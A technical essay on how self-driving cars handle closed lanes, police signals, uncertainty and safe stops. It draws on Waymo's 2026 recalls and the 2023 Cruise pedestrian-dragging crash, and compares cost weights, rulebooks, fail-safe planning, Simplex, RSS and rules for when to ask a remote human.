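In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that one of its cars on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones in Phoenix without recognising the signs. The road authorities had planned these closures, so with an up-to-date map the cars could have excluded the ramps from their routes before setting off. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars identify closures.

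On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes under construction. They drove between cones that marked the lane next to theirs as closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes a video about a Bay Area couple who said their Waymo sped through a construction zone with police following.

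A row of cones can close a lane and still leave gaps wide enough for a car. Boss treated a blockage as gone once it found a wide enough corridor, so it would have counted the lane as open. Software has to recognise that separate objects can together mean "keep out", even when none of them is in the way.

Five of the six Phoenix entries happened on one day and all seven Bay Area entries on another. The cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next to arrive will probably misread it too. Human drivers also misread closures, but each driver judges the closure separately, so the next one may get it right.

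On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall the software in 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driving on freeways without a human driver. In the first version of its report, sent to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised in general terms that the new software would perform better around work zones. In the amended version of 2 July, Waymo specified that the software recognises freeway work zones better, prioritises them more appropriately over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. The software also responds better to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned work zones in advance and to make more remote assistance available to cars that enter them.

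Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and finished by 29 June. Its cars began to return to freeways on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public rides resumed on 29 July, first in Phoenix.

### The autumn incidents

The problem continued after the update, and in November Waymo filed another recall, numbered 26E086. According to the recall documents, there were eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

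Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 incidents in the 40 days to 9 November. These similar totals don't show whether the update helped, because they don't include how many closures the cars met in each period or how many they handled correctly. Waymo also referred to "other events" in the spring without counting them.

Three of the cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The date is uncertain. Rivers dates three entries to 5 November, the day before a police incident, but these may be the three that the recall documents list under 9 November. Waymo called the US 101 events "recent freeway construction zone encounters" in a statement quoted in FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026).

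The police incident took place on northbound I-280, where the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, holding traffic behind its patrol cars so that a crew could clear debris. Potter describes a passenger's video of the incident in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. A Waymo car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and paused. Officers moved their cars to block it, one swerving into the gap, and the Waymo returned to the stopped lane. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. The Highway Patrol said it had no contact with Waymo about the incident, before or after.

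No map could have included this closure. It was marked only by a few police cars, without cones or signs, and the road ahead of them was clear. Software that doesn't recognise what the officers are doing may treat their cars as slow traffic with a gap beside it and drive round them, which is normally the right way to handle slow traffic. Trying one bolder setting after another, as Alice did, helps a car get past a stalled lorry but is harmful when police have closed the road.

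On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from freeways. The ban covers commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active work zones with workers and equipment. The attempt to pass the traffic break also contributed. Groveman pointed out that all this happened after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the May entries. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

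Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere, although the order applies only in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The pause affects the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

On 19 November the company filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where officers direct traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo attributed the closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances, said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from them, and was still working on a remedy. Rivers reports that at the end of November the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. He gives the size of the recalls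 as 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles, but that is the total from the June recall, so someone probably copied it from there.

Waymo's account and the DMV's can both be true. Eleven incidents without a collision are weak evidence that such incidents are safe. If each had an independent 24 per cent chance of a collision, all eleven would still pass without one about one time in twenty. The DMV was judging the danger to people working on the road, which exists before a car hits anyone. Waymo also says that its cars outperform human drivers overall, but they could do so and still pose a high risk in work zones.

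### Wrong priority, failed recognition or both

Waymo said that in the May entries the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failed to recognise the work zone, or both. NHTSA (2026) gives no cause in its own summary, saying only that the software may allow a car to enter a closed zone and keep driving.

An example with invented numbers shows how the explanations differ. Suppose a car comes up behind a hazard in its lane and can either brake or move into the coned-off lane beside it. The software assigns each option a penalty and chooses the option with the lower one. Braking has a penalty of 5, mainly for the risk that someone runs into the back of the car. Moving over has a penalty of C × p, where C is the penalty for entering a closed lane and p is the software's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed.

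| Estimated probability p | Penalty C | Cost of entering | Cost of braking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 5 | Enter |
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 5 | Brake |
| 1.0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | Enter |

With a penalty of 20, the car brakes whenever p is above 5/20, or 0.25. If the lane is closed but the software puts p at only 0.2, the car enters because of poor recognition. With a penalty of 4, it enters even when the lane is certain to be closed (p = 1). Better cameras would not change that, because the penalty is too low.

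The two faults can also combine. When p is 0.2 and the penalty is 20, engineers could prevent the entry by raising either p above 0.25 or the penalty above 25. Neither fault is the sole cause, so "and/or" is a fair description.

The software may also have misjudged the hazard it was avoiding. Suppose it mistook a shadow for a stopped car and raised the cost of braking in lane from 5 to 19. The car would then enter the closed road at p = 0.9, even with a penalty that works well in ordinary conditions. This too would look like giving priority to another hazard, but the repair belongs in the part of the software that detects hazards.

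Engineers can separate these explanations by replaying the recorded scene in a simulator. If they set p to 1 and the car still enters, recognition was not the only problem. If they remove the other hazard and the car stays in its lane, that hazard caused the decision, and they can check whether it was real. Outsiders can't run these tests because Waymo named no hazards in its report and left the space for the cause blank in both versions.

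Waymo's remedy changed both recognition and priority, which suggests that the company found both faults or could not rule either out. The Phoenix entries are easier to explain, because Waymo attributed them to signs that the cars did not recognise. The autumn incidents show that the June changes did not cover every kind of closure, but they do not show which change fell short.

### School buses: the same priorities with new predictions

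An earlier recall is a clearer case of wrong priority, because Waymo explained how the error happened. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles, which include buses. The company wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a car waiting for a school bus could conclude that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive past to get out of the way.

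The cars already had the feature for keeping out of the way, but the trouble began with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how they predicted what other road users were about to do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that driving past the bus carries a penalty of 10, and that staying put carries a penalty of 12 times the probability that the car is impeding someone. If the old software estimated that probability at 0.1, the penalty for staying was 1.2 and the car stayed. If the new software estimates it at 0.9, the penalty for staying is 10.8 and the car leaves. The weights are the same in both cases. They were wrong from the start, since impeding a bus should never carry a larger penalty than illegally passing one, but the mistake had no effect under the old predictions.

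Cost weights are hard to test because a set that passes every test with one version of the prediction software may fail with the next, even if the new predictions are better on average.

In the first known case, on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The updated software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

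However, the school district in Austin, Texas, listed at least five more violations after Waymo had assured it of a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

The remedy may still have done what Waymo described. It dealt with cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then moved off too early. In its investigation, NHTSA defined the problem more broadly, as passing any bus that had its stop arm out, was about to load or unload passengers, or was just finishing. That definition includes cases where a car passes a bus because it never detected the stop arm, and a new ranking of priorities would not prevent those.

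### An officer out of view

The hand-signal recall concerns an order the car did recognise. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer, and that a collision occurred. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished a software update by 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

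One explanation that would fit is that the order lapsed, as far as the software was concerned, when the car lost sight of the officer. Whether losing sight of someone is evidence that they have gone depends on what is in the way. Suppose the software is 90 per cent sure that an officer is still holding back traffic, and a lorry then blocks the view. It would fail to see the officer 95 per cent of the time if the officer were still there, and always if the officer had left. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the officer is still there falls only from 0.9 to

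0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.895.

If the view were clear, and the software missed a visible officer only 5 per cent of the time, the same calculation would give 0.31. Software that treats both situations as "no officer detected" will move off too soon when a lorry blocks its view.

Even at 0.31, the car shouldn't proceed based on probability alone, because an officer's order is a prohibition that stands until someone lifts it. The car needs a clear sign that the order no longer applies, such as a wave from the officer or a clear view of an empty junction with working traffic lights.

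### Penalties, constraints and ranked rules

Better recognition of closures would have prevented the Phoenix entries, but it can't compensate for a penalty that is too low, and it brings false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 stretches of freeway lane is closed, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of closures and mistakes 1 in 1,000 open stretches for closed ones. Over a million stretches, it catches 99 closures, misses one, and raises about 1,000 false alarms. A car that braked hard at every alarm would brake needlessly about ten times for each real closure, and hard braking on a freeway is dangerous.

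An intermediate action helps when the software is unsure. Suppose the car can also enter the lane slowly, with a penalty of 2 for the delay plus 8p for the smaller risk to workers. With the original penalty of 20, entering slowly has a lower expected penalty than entering at full speed when p is above 1/6, and a lower one than braking when p is below 3/8. Waymo's June update similarly slows a car that may be in a work zone. Slowing is a more sensible compromise here than for deep water, since a slower car is less likely to hit a worker and does less harm if it does. But when p is above 3/8 the car should stay out, so the software still needs to recognise the closure.

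Engineers can also raise C, the penalty for entering a closed lane. At C = 100 the car in the example brakes whenever p is above 5 per cent. At C = 1,000 it brakes whenever p is above half a per cent, so it brakes for stray cones. With any finite C, the car will still enter a lane that is certain to be closed if the penalty for braking is higher than C, for example because a lorry behind can't stop.

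Entering a closed lane is sometimes the right choice, such as when moving into an empty coned-off lane avoids a collision with a lorry. This is the best argument for using weights. However, a single penalty treats an empty closed lane the same as one full of workers. A better cost function would estimate separately whether the lane is closed and whether anyone is in it, though this adds another estimate that the software could get wrong.

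Under a hard constraint against entering closed lanes, the car no longer weighs entering against braking. If it is certain that a lane is closed, it stays out, however high the penalty for braking. This would fix the problem of a penalty for entry that is too low, such as 4. But software is rarely certain, so the designer has to choose how probable a closure must be before the constraint applies. If that threshold is 0.1 and the software puts the probability at 0.02, the car still enters, so the constraint doesn't help when the software is poor at recognizing closures.

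A constraint can also leave the car with no permitted action. A car that detects it is already inside a work zone breaks the rule whether it drives on or stops. It needs a way to compare bad options, which a plain prohibition doesn't provide.

In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed a method called a rulebook for comparing possible courses of events by the rules they break. Each rule is a function that scores how badly a course breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. The rules have an order of priority. Course x is at least as good as course y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that y breaks more than x does. If every rule ranks above or below every other, the software compares the courses on the top rule and goes on to the next only if they are equal, as in alphabetical order.

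Here is an invented rulebook for the coned-off lane, with the highest rule first:

| Rule | Brake in lane | Enter the closed lane |
|---|---|---|
| Do not injure anyone | 0 | 0 |
| Follow an officer's directions | 0 | 0 |
| Stay out of closed lanes (metres driven) | 0 | 80 |
| Avoid delay (seconds) | 40 | 0 |

The options are equal on the first two rules, and braking is better on the third. The delay would not change the choice even if it were an hour. A car already in the work zone can use the same table. If nobody is in danger and no officer is present, it takes the shortest way out, because that breaks the third rule least.

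Censi and colleagues let designers leave two rules unranked against each other, so sometimes neither of two options is better. A regulator or manufacturer can then add the missing priorities without rewriting the rest, for example where two countries' traffic laws differ.

Strict ranking also has a problem, similar to Waymo's explanation for the May entries. Suppose braking carries a 2 in 10 million risk of injury and entering the closed lane carries a 1 in 10 million risk. "Do not injure anyone" ranks highest, so the car enters the lane to avoid a tiny additional risk, and the rule about closures has no effect. If the software also underestimates the danger to workers, this will happen often. Designers can make the software ignore differences below some tolerance, but a badly chosen tolerance does the same damage as a bad weight. Still, anyone who inspects a rulebook can see that closures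 rank above delay, which is much harder to see in a formula with dozens of weights.

The remaining option is to keep cars away from places where they choose badly, as Waymo did after the flood and again in November. The car then doesn't have to decide what to do when it meets the danger. This works well for planned work zones listed in a database, but the company can't anticipate traffic breaks and could avoid them only by keeping its cars off freeways altogether.

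### When an officer waves traffic through

The case against absolute rules is strongest where people direct traffic. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules and follow instructions. After a crash, an officer may send cars between the cones and along a closed lane because wreckage blocks the open one. A car with an absolute rule against closed lanes would stop and hold up everyone behind it, perhaps including an ambulance.

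The invented rulebook correctly lets the car enter the closed lane when an officer waves it in, because braking would violate the second rule and entering would violate only the third. But the car may also enter when it mistakes another gesture for a wave. Suppose that a car comes to 100 closures and officers wave it through at 5 of them. The software recognises 95 per cent of genuine waves, and at 2 per cent of the other closures it mistakes some other movement, such as a worker signalling to a colleague, for a wave. On average, it will detect 4.75 genuine waves and 1.9 false ones, so about 29 per cent of the waves it detects will be false.

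A driverless car should need stronger evidence to obey a signal to enter a closed lane than to obey a signal to stop. If it enters wrongly, it may meet people on foot who believe that the cones protect them, whereas a wrong stop usually loses a little time, provided that the car stops somewhere safe. The software could require that the person signaling is wearing a police uniform, that the gesture is aimed at this car, and that other cars are already going through. In a fleet, the movement of other cars is the weakest evidence of the three, because the car in front may be another Waymo making the same mistake.

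## When should it stop, and when is stopping dangerous?

A car that doubts a signal can stop only if it has enough room to brake. Suppose it is travelling at 40 mph (17.9 m/s), its brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the software detects a blockage, and it then slows down at 4 m/s². With speed v, delay t and braking a, it needs

vt + v²/(2a) = 17.9 × 0.5 + 17.9²/(2 × 4) ≈ 9 + 40 = 49 metres.

If the car first detects the blockage at 40 metres, it travels 9 metres during the delay. To stop in the remaining 31, it must brake at about 5.2 m/s². Most cars can do that on a dry road, but not on ice. If the car brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the blockage at 8.5 m/s, or 19 mph.

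The car could also have approached more slowly. At 16 m/s (36 mph), it travels 8 metres during the delay and 32 while braking, so it needs exactly 40 metres to stop. A car that can see only 40 metres ahead, for instance near the top of a hill, therefore has to stay below that speed even if the road looks empty.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses braking of 4 m/s² for emergency stops as a compromise. Gentler braking is more comfortable, but the car has to start braking earlier, so it makes more emergency stops that turn out to be unnecessary.

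### Always having a way to stop

A planner can guarantee that the car is always able to stop by never starting a movement unless a safe stop can follow it. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, call that stop a fail-safe trajectory. Their software repeats these steps several times a second:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a movement, based on what other road users will most likely do.
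2. The software computes every position that the others could legally reach over the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last moment in the proposed movement at which the car could still get to safety.
4. From that moment it plans a fail-safe trajectory. The car brakes if braking is enough and otherwise swerves into the next lane. The trajectory must end in a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
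5. If the software can verify both parts, the car may carry out the movement. If not, it keeps to the last verified trajectory, including the stop at its end.

A car travelling at 17.9 m/s that is 100 metres from a stationary obstacle can continue for 51 metres, or about 2.8 seconds, before it has to brake. It brakes at that point if the software has not verified a new movement.

Pek and Althoff prove by induction that a car stays safe if it follows only verified trajectories. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. If it has a verified trajectory in one planning cycle, then in the next it either has a new one or can finish the old one. The old one is still safe because it already allowed for everything other road users might legally do.

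Pek and Althoff made 127 test drives in a BMW. For some, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side, but the car still stopped in front of a foam dummy. They also recorded people driving a 17 km route near Munich and checked afterwards when the software would have intervened. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64 per cent) would have triggered a fail-safe trajectory. Pek and Althoff judged about half of these justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. Most false alarms occurred because the software did not know who had right of way. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds. The recordings do not measure how many collisions the method would prevent.

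*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* uses "legal safety" to mean that the car never causes an accident while others follow the traffic rules. This guarantee also assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view and that drivers behind keep a safe distance. If the car brakes hard and a tailgater runs into it, the guarantee still holds, because the tailgater broke the rules.

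### A simple controller in reserve

An older design, Simplex, separates performance from safety. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used it to test new controllers and install updates on running systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

The monitor has to switch to the backup while there is still room to avoid a collision. Suppose the backup can only brake, and needs 49 metres to stop the car from 17.9 m/s. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car moves 1.8 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch when the blockage is about 51 metres away. If it waited until 49 metres, the car could pass that point between two checks and be unable to stop in time.

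Simplex suits neural networks because it doesn't require proving anything about the network itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for that reason, since complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

In the traditional version, the backup stays in control for good once the monitor has switched to it. This suits a failing machine, but a taxi that has braked for a pigeon needs to resume normal driving. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the neural network and retrain it after it has made an unsafe choice. The traditional version also requires a backup simple enough for engineers to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with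 checks during operation, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one of its case studies, neural networks prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft, although they occasionally gave unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a similar approach, very close to Pek and Althoff's, in which the system can return at any time to the last safe trajectory it computed.

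Simplex relies on the backup being able to recover from any state it takes over in, and on the monitor receiving correct information. If the software has not detected the blockage, nothing triggers the switch to the backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the idea to perception as well as control. It argues for combining different algorithms or sensors, since two copies of the same software tend to share design faults.

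### Keeping a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from five principles. A car should not hit the one in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It should be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid an accident if it can without causing another.

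For the first principle, they calculate how far a car must stay behind the one ahead:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at rate a during that time and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B. The first three terms give the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car travels. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

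Suppose both cars are travelling at 17.9 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s². The required distance then depends on how hard the car ahead might brake:

| Assumed braking of the car ahead | Distance required |
|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 34 m |
| 10 m/s² | 38 m |
| Stops dead | 54 m |

When the distance becomes too short, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. A collision from behind can happen only after the distance has become unsafe, and when it first becomes unsafe the rear car still has just enough room to stop. A car that always responds properly therefore never hits the one ahead. If there are several cars nearby, the software works out the permitted acceleration for each one and uses the lowest. *Slow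 Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for movement along a lane with a machine-checked proof.

The proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than assumed. If the rear car keeps 34 metres back and the car ahead hits a fallen tree, the rear car may crash too. Assuming that any car might stop instantly would avoid this, but would require such large gaps that traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should help set these numbers, because they determine what a driver may reasonably expect of others.

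Pek and Althoff object that RSS can't give a strong guarantee because it relies on other drivers following common-sense rules. Their own proof has much the same weakness because it relies on other drivers obeying the law, although it accounts for every legal movement.

RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a collision. A car boxed in on a busy road can't stop the cars around it from hitting it, and the only way to rule that out would be to leave it parked. Ahn and colleagues therefore also prove "liveness", meaning that the car eventually reaches its destination. If their car has to give up a lane change, it can stop in a designated area at the end of its lane.

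### One first action for several futures

Often the car can't yet determine whether it has to stop. Suppose it is travelling at 17.9 m/s and detects an object in its lane 70 metres ahead, which could be an empty bag or a heavy box. It can identify the object once it is 40 metres away. The delay before each change in braking is again 0.5 seconds.

| Approach | Braking at first | Braking later, if it is a box |
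|---|---|---|
| Assume a bag | None | 5.2 m/s² |
| Assume a box | 2.6 m/s² | 2.6 m/s² |
| Keep both possibilities open | 1.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² |

In the last row, the car slows to 16 m/s by the time it is 40 metres from the object, where it can still stop in time by braking at 4 m/s². If the object is a bag, slowing down has delayed the car by less than a quarter of a second.

This kind of planning is called contingency planning. The software computes a separate plan for each possible future but starts every plan with the same action. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a 2013 planner by Hardy and Campbell that optimised several paths sharing a first segment. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) requires identical steering and acceleration in every plan until a branching time, so the car can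 delay choosing a plan until it knows more.

The planner also has to decide how much weight to give each possible future. *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) compared two planners in a simulation with a traffic light that might be red. One drove as if the light were green and kept a backup plan for stopping. The other weighed both possibilities from the start and slowed down earlier. The second planner did better when a red light was likely and about as well as the first when it was unlikely.

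All this helps only if what happens is one of the futures the planner considered, and the car finds out in time which one it is. If it still can't identify the object at 40 metres, it has to brake as if for a box. *CoPlanner* (2025) generates several possible futures and gives each the same weight, so a rare disaster may count for too little, as it can whenever a planner minimises an average. According to the 2026 review, most contingency planners also don't explicitly consider what might be hidden from view.

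### The Cruise collision

Each of these methods relies on the software's information about the scene, which is often perfect in tests. *Patronus* (2026) describes a driving planner that reads exact positions and speeds from a simulator, and calls the resulting scores an upper bound on what the planner could achieve with real sensors.

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi with no passengers misjudged what had just happened on a San Francisco street and, on that basis, carried out a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) published two documents it had commissioned: an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a heavily redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combines their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advises readers to assume that both documents show the company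 in the best possible light.

The taxi and a Nissan with a human driver had set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the taxi, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds before or after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
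| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software orders it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, about 6 metres further on |

The taxi's software had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would get in the taxi's way, not whether they might hit each other. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her completely by braking 0.78 seconds before the impact. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted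 to the Nissan hitting her, which happened two seconds earlier. Exponent also concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her, since people take at least a second to react.

The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was so close to the taxi that its laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, and the software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it. The software was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to stop in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic, after a side impact.

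The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software determined that it still had to move over. If the software had identified either the type of collision or the lane correctly, the taxi would apparently have stayed where it was. Instead it dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that she survived with severe injuries.

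Her feet and lower legs were visible to one of the taxi's cameras throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The taxi stopped only because her body was holding back one of its wheels, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the collision. The taxi did what its designers had programmed it to do after a side impact. A fail-safe planner with the same information would probably have allowed the pull-over too, because its safety proof would have relied on a model with nobody under the taxi.

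The software had evidence that its model of the scene was incomplete. It had been tracking a pedestrian a few metres away and had lost her, and then the taxi had hit something. Koopman argues that the taxi should therefore have stayed still until someone at Cruise's remote assistance centre had checked the scene. Staff there connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already moving by then. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

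A rough comparison with invented numbers supports waiting. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone is under the car, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that another vehicle hits the stationary car in the next minute and injures someone. Moving off is then about 100 times as likely to injure someone as waiting a minute for help.

### In the lane, at the kerb or further on

A car in a minimal risk condition has reached a stable stopped state, but as Koopman points out, its risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible. The danger depends on where the car stops and what it does to get there.

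| Choice | Who bears most of the risk | What the car needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | People in the car and in vehicles coming up behind | Working brakes |
| Pull over | Cyclists, pedestrians and anyone close to the car or under it | A correct map and a clear view of the space around it |
| Drive on slowly | Passengers and people ahead | Nearly everything it needs for normal driving |

Stopping in the lane is the simplest option, and on a city street with a 25 mph limit, like the one in San Francisco, drivers behind can usually stop too. Stopping is more dangerous on a motorway at night. Exponent cites research in which drivers took 2 to 3 seconds to respond to unexpected hazards in the dark. A driver travelling at 65 mph who reacts after 2.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 143 metres to avoid a stationary car, but only 84 metres if the car ahead is still moving at 20 mph. Carrying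 on slowly to the next exit can therefore protect the people behind, provided the car can still detect the road ahead.

A car that stops in its lane can also harm people elsewhere, for instance by delaying an ambulance. This gets worse when many cars stop at once, as Waymo's did during a power cut in San Francisco.

Pulling over reduces these risks but moves some of the danger to people beside the road. Only flexible posts separated the Cruise taxi from a cycle lane on its right. Cyclists and pedestrians have less protection than people in cars, and they gain nothing from the taxi's trip.

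Driving on is the best choice for a self-driving car on a railway crossing or in a tunnel with a fire, but a poor one if the car can't tell what is ahead. The Waymo car that slowed down for floodwater and then drove into it should have stopped.

Cruise had graded procedures for faults in its vehicles. With a minor fault, the car finished its shift. With a more serious one, it finished its trip under stricter limits and returned for repair. As faults became more serious still, the response changed to pulling over, then to stopping away from places such as junctions, and in the worst case to stopping quickly in the lane. These grades reflect how well the car can still drive, which is a sensible starting point because a car with failing steering shouldn't try to reach the kerb. But they don't take into account who is nearby, and even a car in perfect working order can be dangerous to move if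 someone is lying underneath it.

### What drones do when they lose contact

Drones follow much simpler procedures when they lose the radio link to their pilot. A small drone typically hovers for a few seconds, climbs to a preset height, flies back to its starting point and lands. Before take-off, the pilot can often choose another response, such as landing on the spot. A large uncrewed aircraft usually follows a route programmed in advance and transmits code 7400 to signal a lost link. Air traffic controllers then know where it will go and can keep other aircraft away.

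These procedures depend on assumptions too. A drone 3 km from home that flies at 10 m/s needs 5 minutes to return in still air, but 10 minutes against a wind of 5 m/s, and its battery may not last that long. If it climbs to a preset height of 50 metres and a 60-metre crane is in its path, it may hit the crane unless it can detect obstacles.

Still, the drone's decision is easier, because it only has to establish that the link is gone. The Cruise taxi had to work out what it had hit, where that person was, and which lane it was in. The air also usually has more free space than a street, so one response can work for a drone in most places. No single response works for every fault in a car, and a car can keep driving after losing its link because its driving software is on board.

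A fixed rule could still work for a car where the trigger is equally simple. After any contact with something that might be a person, the car could brake and stay put until someone has checked around and under it. This rule would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane for several minutes after it had knocked over a traffic cone. Koopman suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged the company to make its cars clear the road quickly.

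## When should it ask a person?

A car that stays put until someone has checked around it needs a quick response because it may be blocking a lane. That person may also have other cars to deal with, so the software needs a rule for deciding when a question is worth asking.

The basic rule is to ask when the expected loss from acting alone exceeds the cost of the question plus the cost of waiting for the answer. This is the value of information again, applied to a source that takes up someone's time. People make mistakes too, so *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also counts the loss to expect from the expert's own errors. With waiting included, the agent should ask when

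L_alone > L_person + c + wT

L_alone is the expected loss if the agent acts on its own judgment, and L_person is the expected loss if it follows the person's answer. Asking the question adds a loss of c, each minute of waiting adds a loss of w, and T is the expected wait in minutes.

Suppose a car reaches a junction where the traffic lights are dark. It has a 1 in 100 chance of misjudging whether to go, and its designers count a mistake as 500 minutes of delay, so L_alone is 5. A remote assistant gets 1 in 500 such questions wrong, so L_person is 1. Answering takes a minute of the assistant's time, which counts as 1, and each minute the car waits also counts as 1. If the wait is half a minute, the total for asking is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, which is less than 5, so the car should ask. The two options are equal at a wait of 3 minutes. If the car is also holding up four others, each minute of waiting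 counts as 5, and the options are equal at 36 seconds.

Under this rule, an agent doesn't necessarily ask when it is most uncertain. If rain has blurred the camera so badly that the assistant would also be guessing, asking only adds delay. A person who can phone the police about a closed road is worth asking even when the car is fairly confident.

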